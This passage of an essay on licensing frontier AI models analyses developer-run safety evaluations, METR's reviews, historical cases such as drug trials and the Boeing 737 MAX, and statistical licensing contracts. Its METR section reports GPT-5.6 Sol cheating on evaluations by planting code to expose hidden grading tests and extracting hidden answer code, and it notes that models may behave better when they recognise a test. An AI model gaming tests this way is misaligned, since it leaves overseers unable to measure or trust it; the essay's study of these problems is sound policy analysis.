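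The developer also chooses how much effort to put into testing, which is harder for outsiders to see. Testers have to bring out, or elicit, a model's abilities by giving it good instructions, suitable tools, enough time and sometimes extra training. A developer will work hard for a high score it can advertise, but it may gain from making less effort on a safety test, where a low score can spare it an expensive safeguard. In a June 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the AI policy commentator Zach Stein-Perlman accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of eliciting too little and of publishing too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered. He also complained that the companies often reported high scores, especially on biological weapons and hacking, without explaining why those results implied safety.

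Reed and colleagues found some support for his complaint about disclosure. They compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard of 28 criteria that all three researchers had helped to write. None of the reports gave full details of how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, and none stated which findings would have refuted the company's conclusion. For its best-documented test, the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, while the Gemini report met 5 of 19 for its own. These were among the most detailed reports in the industry, so the average report was presumably worse. The companies published all three reports before the standard existed, and the comparison covers only what they wrote down, so a developer may have tested more thoroughly than its report suggests.

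A licensor could also mistake complete documentation for good testing, which would be more dangerous than the reverse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for combining published test results, warns that developers may treat a high score for complete documentation as proof of good testing. If a licensor awards marks for filling in every field, applicants will fill them all in, but the test they describe could still be weak.

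### Scoring: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used its standard set of software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it planted code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

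METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. All three calculations used the same model, tasks and recorded attempts.

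Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the lowest figure put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would have put it far ahead of anything METR could measure. Suppose a licensor required extra safeguards for every model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have avoided them if the testers counted cheating as failure, but not if they discarded the cheating attempts or counted them as successes.

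None of these scoring methods is obviously right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure makes sense for measuring programming skill. But for a licensor worried about hacking, the break-in to the grading system may be the most important result of the test, and the usual method records it as a lack of ability. METR had the advantage of choosing its method before it saw this model. An applicant that chooses afterwards can pick whichever method suits its application and give a respectable reason for it.

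METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far more capable than its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. Although METR was an independent tester with access to the model and its unedited written reasoning, it based this conclusion partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

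### What outside reviewers found behind the reports

Outsiders can at least try to reproduce scores, but developers also use evidence from inside the company. METR's reviews of two Anthropic reports give a rare view of this evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests in this area, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

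The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the probability was 1 percent and one who thought it was 45 percent would both have chosen it, so even if every employee had chosen it, the survey would not have shown that the risk was very low. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level.

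Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five employees had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the other four, though METR had only summaries of those conversations. But if a company queries only the unfavourable answers, any changes to the total can only be in its favour, even if everyone is honest.

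The public could have learned part of this without METR, because Anthropic's system card for the model (the public report issued with its release) mentioned the five original answers and the follow-up. The missing answer became known only because METR could question the company. A licensor that received only the finished report would have read that all 16 employees agreed.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion, largely because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. METR (2026) had also relied partly on public use in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It found several weak steps in the argument, and its main disagreement was over the tests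 of the model's conduct, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A licensor deciding before release has no record of public use to make up for a weak report.

The reviewers depended on the companies too. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review of the research-automation report, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that rested on confidential information. METR says neither company used these powers to change METR's conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up the right to approve the text, but each could withdraw beforehand without any announcement.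 This recreates Dye's problem, because the public cannot distinguish a company that withdrew after bad findings from one that never took part. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

Outside work of this kind has also been a small part of what developers publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), external evaluations took up 2 of the 122 pages in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.

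### Developers who believe their own forecasts

The problems described so far could arise whether a company knows its model is dangerous or thinks it is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) assumes that developers sincerely expect less harm from their products than the rest of society does, and that neither side changes its view. In the paper's economic model, a developer releases its product whenever the price users will pay exceeds the harm the developer expects. Making the developer pay for the damage afterwards does not solve the problem, because it uses the same optimistic forecast to estimate what it will owe.

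In the worked example, the threat of paying for all the damage kept a high-risk developer from applying, because it expected to pay $2 billion. If the developer thinks the $20 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening instead of 10 percent, it expects to pay only $200 million, which is less than its profit, so it applies. Any estimate below 2 percent has the same effect, even if the company could pay the whole $20 billion. An auditor looking for concealed test results would find none. Guerreiro and colleagues call this optimism a natural assumption but do not measure it. It is plausible, since people who think a product is too dangerous are less likely to spend years building it, but nobody has shown how large the bias is at AI companies.

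Developers don't always play down their risks. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recounts that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all stopped saying that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities and started saying that their most powerful models might have them. But no authority could have refused them a licence for admitting this. The admission also moved the argument from the models' capabilities to their safeguards, which are harder for a licensor to check.

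### Would rival developers tell the licensor more?

A licensor that distrusts one applicant might ask that applicant's competitors, who understand the technology and have no reason to protect the applicant. Callander and Li (2024) show in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* why the competitors' advice can be unhelpful. In their model, a regulator decides whether to allow a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market, and the others, the entrants, earn nothing unless the regulator approves. If it does, the firm with the best product takes the whole market. The regulator wants high quality and suffers an additional loss if the winning product is bad enough to cause harm. The firms know how good all the products are, but the regulator does not, and the firms can only make recommendations.

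An entrant has nothing to lose, so it recommends approval whenever its product would win the market, even if the product is harmful. The regulator therefore can't learn anything about the product's quality from the entrant's recommendation. An incumbent already has a profitable product and recommends approval only if the new technology would earn it more. The regulator can trust the incumbent's recommendation to approve, but the incumbent keeps quiet about good technologies that would let a competitor take its market.

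More competitors make this worse. Suppose each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator is so averse to harm that it approves only on the incumbent's advice. With one firm, the regulator approves half the time and is always right. With five firms, the chance that at least one new product is an improvement rises to 97 percent, but the incumbent will report an improvement only if it owns the best product, so the regulator approves only 19 percent of the time. With ten firms, it approves 10 percent of the time. Callander and Li find that such a regulator would do better to give the incumbent a monopoly.

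A less cautious regulator makes the opposite mistake and approves harmful products. Once there are enough firms, it expects the best product to be good and approves by default. It then disregards the incumbent's objections as soon as any entrant asks for approval.

In the 1930s, for example, the dominant broadcaster, RCA, told American regulators that FM radio signals would interfere with existing AM stations and with early television. The regulators could not test this claim and restricted FM, which held the better technology back for well over a decade.

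Two assumptions limit what this means for AI. First, with three or more firms, there is also an outcome in which all of them tell the truth, because the regulator can spot a single liar. Callander and Li set it aside because firms with nothing to gain would not bother to lobby. Second, they exclude hard evidence, and say that their model does not apply where firms can prove their claims. It therefore has little bearing on test logs, but applies much better to forecasts nobody can check in advance, such as how attackers will use a cyber model or how much a delay would harm defenders. A rival with a similar AI model awaiting approval has reason to play down the dangers, while a market leader with nothing new to sell has reason to exaggerate them. A licensor should ask rivals for experiments it can repeat, and give little weight to their general opinions.

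### Drug trials

The best evidence on what happens when the seller pays for the test comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane network of medical reviewers, collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

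The reviewers also checked for the usual signs of poor research, such as patients or doctors knowing who had received the real drug. Sponsored studies were better at preventing this and no worse on most other measures, so the reviewers concluded that standard quality checks could not explain the difference. Companies may choose weaker rival treatments for comparison or describe the same results more favorably. They may also test more promising drugs, so the 27 percent isn't a measure of bias alone. But it suggests that a licensor could receive evidence that passes every item on a good-practice checklist and is still slanted, much as *Evaluation Cards* warns for AI.

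*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) traced selective reporting directly by searching the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered with the FDA. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or doubtful, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive, and 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51 percent. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

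The FDA had all the results, including the bad ones, because companies had to register their trials and submit what they found. Doctors saw only a selection. This is quite hopeful for AI, because a licensor can defend itself against selective reporting if it learns of each test before the developer runs it and knows how the developer will score it. Enforcing this would be harder than in medicine, because a drug trial needs hospitals and hundreds of patients, while an AI developer can test in secret on its own computers and repeat the test until the model passes.

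### Banks' own risk models

Banks must hold capital, money from their owners that can absorb losses, in proportion to the risk of their loans. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, supervisors let large banks estimate part of that risk with their own models. Supervisors had to approve the models, but a bank with a lower estimate could hold less capital and lend more.

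*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses German loan records to compare loans under the new and old rules over the same period, which was possible because banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages. Under the new rules, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted. These loans also defaulted more often than loans under the old rules, yet the banks had to hold less capital against them.

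The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which they would have had little reason to do if they really thought the loans were safe. The paper concludes that the banks knew about the extra risk and priced it in. This is useful evidence against sincere optimism, at least in banking, and a licensor could look for something similar. If a developer tells the licensor that its cyber model is low-risk, but forbids its own engineers to run it on the company network or demands unusual protection from liability in its contracts, the licensor should ask why.

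Much of the rest does not carry over to AI. Many loans default every year, so a bank supervisor can compare forecasts with results and detect an error of half a percentage point. Nobody could check an AI model's estimated 0.25 percent chance of causing a disaster this way, because even a high-risk model would usually get through its commercial life without causing one. Even with all their data, bank supervisors approved models whose estimates proved too low.

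### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

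*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a safety analysis in which Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault in MCAS, a flight-control system, within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, so that a single activation could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who represented the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

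Boeing had a strong reason to make MCAS look unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots of the new model. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements about when MCAS could operate. But the four-second assumption and the weak flow of information about design changes had already caused much of the harm.

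The case is a reason to doubt that liability will make developers careful. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, far more than it could have saved by avoiding simulator training. The people who made the decisions presumably did not expect a crash, and they had schedules and sales targets to meet in the meantime.

The Boeing case is also relevant to plans to place evaluators inside AI companies. Working on site was not enough at Boeing, where the inspectors depended on the company for their pay and careers. Evaluators employed by the government, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would avoid that conflict of interest. In a field trial with pollution auditors in India, a reform that included changing who chose and paid the auditors made their reports more accurate. Government evaluators would still need to be told about every change to a model after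 their first assessment, and AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft.

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. A licensor could similarly order a developer to switch off an AI model that runs only on the developer's computers. But it could not recall a model whose weights the developer had published or a thief had copied, so the safety evidence for such a model would have to be right before release.

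## How strict should the test be when developers choose whether to apply?

A licensor sees only the models that developers submit, and the strictness of its test affects which ones they submit. If approval is worth billions and an unsafe model has some chance of passing, a developer may pay for the test even though it expects the model to fail. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows how strict a test must be to make this gamble unprofitable. Its main example is a company that knows its drug doesn't work, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that knows its model is unsafe.

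### The C/R rule

Let C be what the test costs the applicant, R the profit from approval before subtracting that cost, and α (alpha) the probability that an unsafe model passes. A developer that knows its model is unsafe can expect to gain αR − C by applying. It won't apply if this is negative, so the licensor needs α to be below C/R.

Suppose the test costs a developer $20 million and approval is worth $2 billion, so C/R is 1 percent. Suppose also that the licensor accepts a 5 percent chance of a false positive, as many scientific fields do. A developer that knew its model was unsafe would fail 19 times out of 20, but would still gain $80 million on average by applying (5 percent of $2 billion, less the cost of the test).

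C includes only what the developer would save by not applying. The cost of training the model doesn't count, because the developer has already spent that money. R includes everything the developer gains from approval, such as sales and easier fundraising.

The same test can work well or badly depending on R, the value of approval to the developer. In an example from Bates and colleagues, a drug trial costs $10 million, and 5 percent of useless drugs and 80 percent of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company would lose $5 million on average by testing a useless drug, so only effective drugs come to trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would be useless. Cutting α, the share of useless drugs that pass, to 0.5 percent would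 make testing them unprofitable again.

A statistical contract is a rule, fixed before testing, that ties what an applicant may earn to the evidence. The simplest kind is a pass-or-fail licence, while others pay more for stronger results. In every case, the expected earnings of an applicant with an unsafe model must not exceed C. Bates and colleagues prove that a licensor should insist on this condition if it has no idea how many potential applicants have unsafe models and wants to protect itself against the worst case. The worst outcome is then that it approves nothing. Otherwise, if nearly all candidate models are unsafe, their developers will apply in large numbers and the approvals will do more harm than good.

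Bates and colleagues also applied the rule to simplified versions of FDA practice, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. The table shows how much a company could expect to gain or lose by submitting a drug that it knows is no better than a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
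|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | About zero | +$450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last row is looser than normal FDA practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. The figures leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which make bluffing less attractive. Aleksey Tetenov, who proposed the C/R threshold in 2016, concluded that an α of up to 15 percent would deter bluffing for an average drug. Bates and colleagues get stricter limits because they consider unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs.

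### Cheap evaluations and large revenues

An automated evaluation of an AI model may cost far less than a drug trial, but the model may earn as much as a successful drug. If the test in the $2 billion example cost $1 million instead of $20 million, the licensor would have to cut α from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000.

A much stricter test need not be much longer. Suppose the licensor considers a model unsafe if at least 1 percent of attacks get past its filters. Testers launch independent attacks, and the model passes only if the filters stop them all. To keep α below 5 percent, the testers need 299 attacks, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 0.05. They need 459 attacks for 1 percent and 757 for 0.05 percent. Reducing α from 5 percent to 0.05 percent, a hundredfold cut, therefore takes only about two and a half times as many attacks.

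The stricter test also fails more safe models. If a model's filters let through one attack in 10,000, it would pass the 757-attack test 93 percent of the time. If they let through one in 1,000, still only a tenth of the limit, it would pass the 299-attack test 74 percent of the time and the 757-attack test only 47 percent of the time. The licensor can reduce these false refusals by running more attacks and allowing a few to succeed.

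This calculation applies when a model is presumed unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise, as in a safety case. If a model is instead cleared whenever an evaluation finds no signs of danger, it is presumed safe. A short or careless evaluation of this kind will clear most unsafe models too, so α may be closer to 100 percent than to 1 percent.

### What a deposit does to small developers

Some tests are hard to lengthen, such as studies in which volunteers attempt a dangerous task with the model's help. For these, the licensor can instead require a deposit, D, which the applicant loses if its model fails. An applicant that knows its model is unsafe can then expect to gain αR − C − (1 − α)D. With the 5 percent test, a cost of $20 million and an approval worth $2 billion, a deposit of about $84 million reduces the expected gain to zero, and a larger one makes it negative. Because the developer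 pays the deposit in advance, it can't escape the penalty by going bankrupt, as it can with damages.

This deposit would matter little to a large company with a safe model. If the model passes 95 percent of the time, the deposit costs the company $4.2 million on average, while approval is worth $2 billion. A small developer with an equally safe model worth $100 million would also gain from applying, by about $71 million on average. But it would first have to raise $104 million for the test and the deposit, more than the licence would bring in, and it would have a one-in-20 chance of losing all that money. If it can't raise the money, the deposit keeps a safe model off the market.

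The small developer's C/R is 20 percent, so the 5 percent test would make bluffing unprofitable even without a deposit. Its model could be as dangerous as a large company's, but the developer has less to gain from a lucky pass. The deposit should therefore rise with R, with a minimum of (αR − C)/(1 − α). The developer knows R better than the licensor does and would understate it. The licensor could hold the developer to its estimate by capping its earnings under the licence at that amount.

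### Ten tries at a 1 percent test

An unsafe model that takes ten independent tests, each with an α of 1 percent, has a 9.6 percent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>). If every attempt costs the full $20 million, repeating the test is not profitable on average. But if the developer can run ten tests in private for a total of $20 million and submit only one that the model passed, it can expect to gain $171 million.

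The licensor should therefore base C on the cheapest additional attempt. If a rerun costs $100,000 in computing time and approval is worth $2 billion, α must be below 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000.

Ten runs of the same test on the same model wouldn't be independent, since the model would tend to fail the same questions each time. But a developer can reword the instructions, adjust the filters or draw new questions, and each change gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. Some changes also make the model safer, so a licensor should want developers to make those. The licensor could allow ten attempts with an α of 0.1 percent each, which keeps the total chance of an unsafe model passing by luck below 1 percent. This works only if the licensor knows about every attempt, as the FDA does with registered trials.

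### Who decides when testing stops?

A developer can also exploit luck within a single test by watching the results and stopping at a favourable moment. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) designed contracts that remain safe when applicants do this. The licensor keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. It chooses the scoring rule so that an unsafe model's score averages no more than 1, no matter when the applicant stops. An unsafe model then has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching a score of *a*. A licensor that requires a score of 100 therefore keeps α at or below 1 percent, even if the developer checks the score after every result and continues for as long as it likes.

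In the filter test, the score could rise by 0.91 percent for every attack the filters stop and fall by 90 percent for every attack that gets through. If 1 percent of attacks get through, the gains and losses cancel out on average. A model that stops every attack reaches a score of 100 after 509 attacks, slightly more than the 459 it would need in the fixed test. But one successful attack doesn't fail the model, as it would in the fixed test, because the developer can make up for it with about 254 more blocked attacks.

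Chugg and colleagues also show how an applicant could start earning before the test ends. A payment of *r* dollars at a score of *a* uses *r*/*a* dollars of a budget C. If C is $20 million, a limited release worth $200 million at a score of 20 uses $10 million, or half the budget. The developer would then need a score of 180 to earn another $1.8 billion. Without the early release, it could have earned the same $2 billion total at a score of 100.

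The guarantee covers a single stream of data, for which the applicant pays the entry cost once. It does not cover a developer that abandons a disappointing stream and secretly starts another. With ten such streams, an unsafe model again has up to about a 10 percent chance of reaching 100. Some developers of safe models may also find the contract unattractive, because if evidence builds up slowly and they put little value on later income, they may not recover the entry cost even with the best strategy.

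In these contracts the applicant decides when to stop, although the licensor can commit to a stopping rule of its own at the start. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) describes a model by McClellan in which the firm decides when to stop a public experiment, and the regulator lowers its standard over time so that the firm doesn't give up too soon. Malladi says that Henry and Ottaviani (2019) used a similar model to compare ways of dividing the power to make binding commitments between the regulator and the firm. Their regulator and firm share the same information, so the model is more about how much research to do than about an applicant that hides what it knows. Either model would be hard to apply if the licensor can't watch the developer's experiments.

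### Safe developers that stay away

Bates and colleagues focus on keeping bad products out. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) also count the good products a regulator loses, including those whose makers never apply. In their model, the applicant decides whether to apply and how much data to collect.

The critical threshold is the value of α at which a firm whose product only just meets the required standard would break even by applying. If α is below this threshold, no firm submits a bad product, so lowering α further to make the test stricter can't prevent any more false approvals and only loses more good products. If α is above the threshold, every firm with a good product applies, but so do some firms with bad products. The best α is therefore never below the threshold, and it may be above it if the regulator is especially worried about false refusals.

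A regulator that looks only at its own files could misjudge the effect of changing the test's strictness. When it loosens the test, firms whose products are slightly better than the standard start to apply, and many of them fail. The share of good applicants it refuses can therefore rise even though it loses fewer good products overall.

Hossain and colleagues tested their model against rough public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. The median heart drug had fixed costs of $141 million and revenue of about $3.56 billion, a ratio of 4 percent. They conclude that the conventional 5 percent threshold is about right for a drug with median revenue. For a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 10 and 20 percent, so a 5 percent test might discourage companies from developing some effective drugs.

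The match with 5 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The FDA usually expects two successful trials, and by Bates and colleagues' figures, a placebo would pass both only once in 1,600 attempts. The fixed costs also include research and development, which a company has already paid for by the time its product is finished. The same is true of a developer with a trained AI model, so the relevant fixed cost, C, is much smaller and the critical threshold much stricter.

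A single threshold for every applicant also causes problems when revenues differ. With a test that costs $20 million, the C/R rule allows an α of up to 20 percent for a specialised model worth $100 million, but only 1 percent for a general model worth $2 billion. Giving every applicant the 1 percent test would therefore burden small developers more than deterrence requires. Min (2023) studied a related problem in drug approval, in which, according to Bates and colleagues, firms of different sizes choose between cheap and expensive trials.

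### Developers that are unsure, and developers that dislike risk

Most developers do not know whether their model is unsafe, and this weakens the C/R rule considerably. Suppose the test costs $20 million, approval is worth $2 billion, and 95 percent of safe models pass. The licensor sets α at 0.5 percent, half the rule's 1 percent limit. A developer that is 99 percent sure its model is unsafe would still gain about $9 million on average by applying, because the 1 percent chance that the model is safe is worth $19 million to it. If every applicant were like this, about a third of the approved models would be unsafe.

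*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) calculates the largest share of approved products that could be bad, given that their makers thought it worthwhile to apply. If applicants care only about average profit, the share is at most αR/C. This limit is 10 percent when α is a tenth of C/R, but 100 percent when α equals C/R, which gives the licensor no guarantee. In the cyber model example, approval was worthwhile only if the probability of a high-risk model was below about 23 percent. To guarantee this when C/R is 1 percent, the licensor would have to set α at or below about 0.23 percent.

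Hossain and colleagues advise against making the test stricter by going below the critical threshold, but they assume that applicants know how good their products are. Frontier models can surprise their own developers, so the stricter test seems more appropriate for AI, even though it would keep more safe models off the market.

Applicants that dislike risk need less deterrence. In one of Shi and colleagues' simulated cases, a firm with 20 units of money pays 10 for a test and earns 100 if approved. To deter a firm that is indifferent to risk from submitting a product it knows is bad, α, the chance that a bad product passes, can be no higher than C/R, which is 10 percent here. By their formula, an α of up to about 22 percent would still deter a highly risk-averse firm. A licensor that wrongly treats risk-averse firms as indifferent to risk may set a test so strict that nobody applies.

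Relaxing the test for frontier developers on these grounds would be unwise. A very large company can easily afford to lose $20 million, so it will probably base its decision almost entirely on average profit. A start-up that is about to run out of money may even prefer a gamble. Shi and colleagues' results do not cover applicants that like risk, and even the C/R rule can be too lenient for them.

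### Approval graded by evidence

In Malladi's own model, the regulator can approve a product for part of the market, or after a delay. It doesn't know how common good and bad products are, and firms can hide their failed trials. The regulator expects the public to eventually discover the product's quality, and wants to limit the worst criticism it could face when that happens.

Partial approval can help even when there is no evidence. In the cyber model example, a mistaken full approval could cost $1.5 billion and a mistaken refusal $450 million. If the licensor allows release to 23 percent of the market, and harms and benefits are proportional to market share, the mistake costs at most $346 million either way.

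When firms can produce evidence, the regulator grants more approval to firms that show more of it. How much evidence a firm provides depends on the ratio of the cost of a successful trial to the benefit of approval, much as in the C/R rule. This ratio is an imperfect guide to quality because some firms test more cheaply or market their products better. Malladi therefore finds that the regulator can't screen out every bad product.

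If critics also blame the regulator for the costs it imposes on firms, the regulator should give some approval even to firms that show no evidence. Firms with better products can then qualify for more approval with less evidence. The regulator may also refuse to offer full approval, however strong the evidence, because the best firms would spend too much on more trials to earn it.

This is poor advice for a licensor of frontier models. Limiting a release to fewer customers does little good if one of them could cause the whole $20 billion disaster, or if a thief copies the model. Malladi also assumes that a product's quality becomes known whatever the regulator decides, but a high-risk model may go years without causing a disaster. And a regulator that tries to minimise criticism won't always minimise harm. Malladi's model may be more useful for predicting how officials will behave, since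 it explains why they sometimes delay approval even when they are not waiting for new information.

### When an unsafe model passes more often than planned

The C/R rule works only if the licensor knows α, so much depends on who draws the test data. The mathematical results above mostly assume that the data come honestly from the product. If the developer can influence the test or its scoring, an unsafe model might pass half the time instead of 1 percent, and in the $2 billion example the developer could then expect to gain $980 million. A model that recognises the test can also raise α, even if the developer is honest.

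The cost of failing also does little to deter overly optimistic developers, because they don't expect their models to fail. A test with an α of 1 percent would still stop 99 out of 100 unsafe models, provided it measures the right thing.

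## Can developers be made to stake money on their own test results?

A pass-or-fail licence is worth as much after a narrow pass as after an excellent one. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Anurag Singh and four colleagues propose licences whose value changes with every test result. The developer pays an entry fee, chooses how much of it to risk on each test, and may earn no more from the model than the licence's final value. The licensor checks whether the developer will bet its own money that the model complies, and doesn't have to prove that the model is unsafe.

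### The licence formula

After a series of tests, the licence is worth

C × [1 + λ(*h*<sub>1</sub> − τ)] × [1 + λ(*h*<sub>2</sub> − τ)] × … × [1 + λ(*h*<sub>n</sub> − τ)], up to a maximum of R.

- C is the entry fee and the licence's starting value.
- *h* is the score on one test, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
- τ (tau) is the average score that a compliant model must exceed.
- λ (lambda) is the size of the bet. The developer sets it before each test and can change it between tests. It can't be negative, or so large that a failure would push the licence's value below zero.
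- R is the most the developer can earn.

Suppose the fee is $20 million, the cap is $2 billion, and the model's filters must stop more than 95 percent of attacks. The developer knows that its filters stop 99 percent and chooses a λ of 0.84. Each blocked attack multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.84 × 0.05, or 1.042. Each successful attack multiplies it by 1 − 0.84 × 0.95, or 0.202. After 99 blocked attacks and one successful attack, the stake has grown about twelvefold, to $237 million.

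The table compares this model with one that stops exactly 95 percent of attacks and therefore just misses the requirement.

| Failures in 100 tests | Value of the licence | Chance if filters stop 99% | Chance if filters stop 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.2 billion | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1 | $237 million | 37% | 3% |
| 2 | $46 million | 18% | 8% |
| 3 or more | $9 million or less | 8% | 88% |

The 99 percent model's licence is worth $545 million on average, and the 95 percent model's is worth $20 million, which equals the fee. On each test, a model with a true pass rate of *p* multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(*p* − τ) on average. If *p* is no higher than τ, the average multiplier is never more than 1, whatever λ the developer chooses. Raising the bet after a lucky streak doesn't help, because the next test is no more favourable than the last.

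The choice of λ depends on how good the developer thinks its model is. For a model that passes 99 percent of tests, 0.84 gives the fastest long-run growth, and the stake typically reaches the $2 billion cap after about 190 tests. For a model that passes 96 percent, the best value is 0.21, and betting 0.84 would usually shrink the stake. A developer that cared only about average profit would bet more. At the highest permitted λ, about 1.05, the stake on the 99 percent model reaches the cap if the model passes 90 tests in a row, which has a 40 percent chance, but a single failure before then reduces the stake to zero.

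Statisticians call the licence's value divided by the fee an e-value. Like the running score in Chugg and colleagues' contracts, it averages no more than 1 for a non-compliant model. Bates and colleagues proved that the licences that make bluffing unprofitable correspond one-to-one with e-values. According to *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), an applicant that cares only about average profit expects to gain C × (average e-value − 1), where C is the fee. The average e-value therefore determines whether applying is worthwhile, as well as limiting lucky passes, in line with the C/R rule.

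*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) recommends offering every licence that meets this condition, because removing any of them could only discourage makers of good products. The developer then has to find a licence that suits its model, and the licensor checks that the licence would not be profitable for a non-compliant one. A licensor that has only an ordinary significance test can multiply the fee by 1/(2√*p*) to get the value of the result, where *p* is the probability that a non-compliant model would do as well by luck. If *p* is one in 10,000, the result would be worth 50 times the fee.

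Singh and colleagues assume that developers are rational and, in their basic model, that developers know how good their AI models are. But the licence still protects the public if a developer is too optimistic because, unlike the threat of damages, the limit on what the developer may sell depends on the test results rather than its own forecast. If a developer believes its filters stop 99 percent of attacks when they really stop 90 percent, it pays the fee and bets 0.84, and after 100 tests its licence is worth about $270,000 on average.

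### When a mixture of forbidden models is allowed

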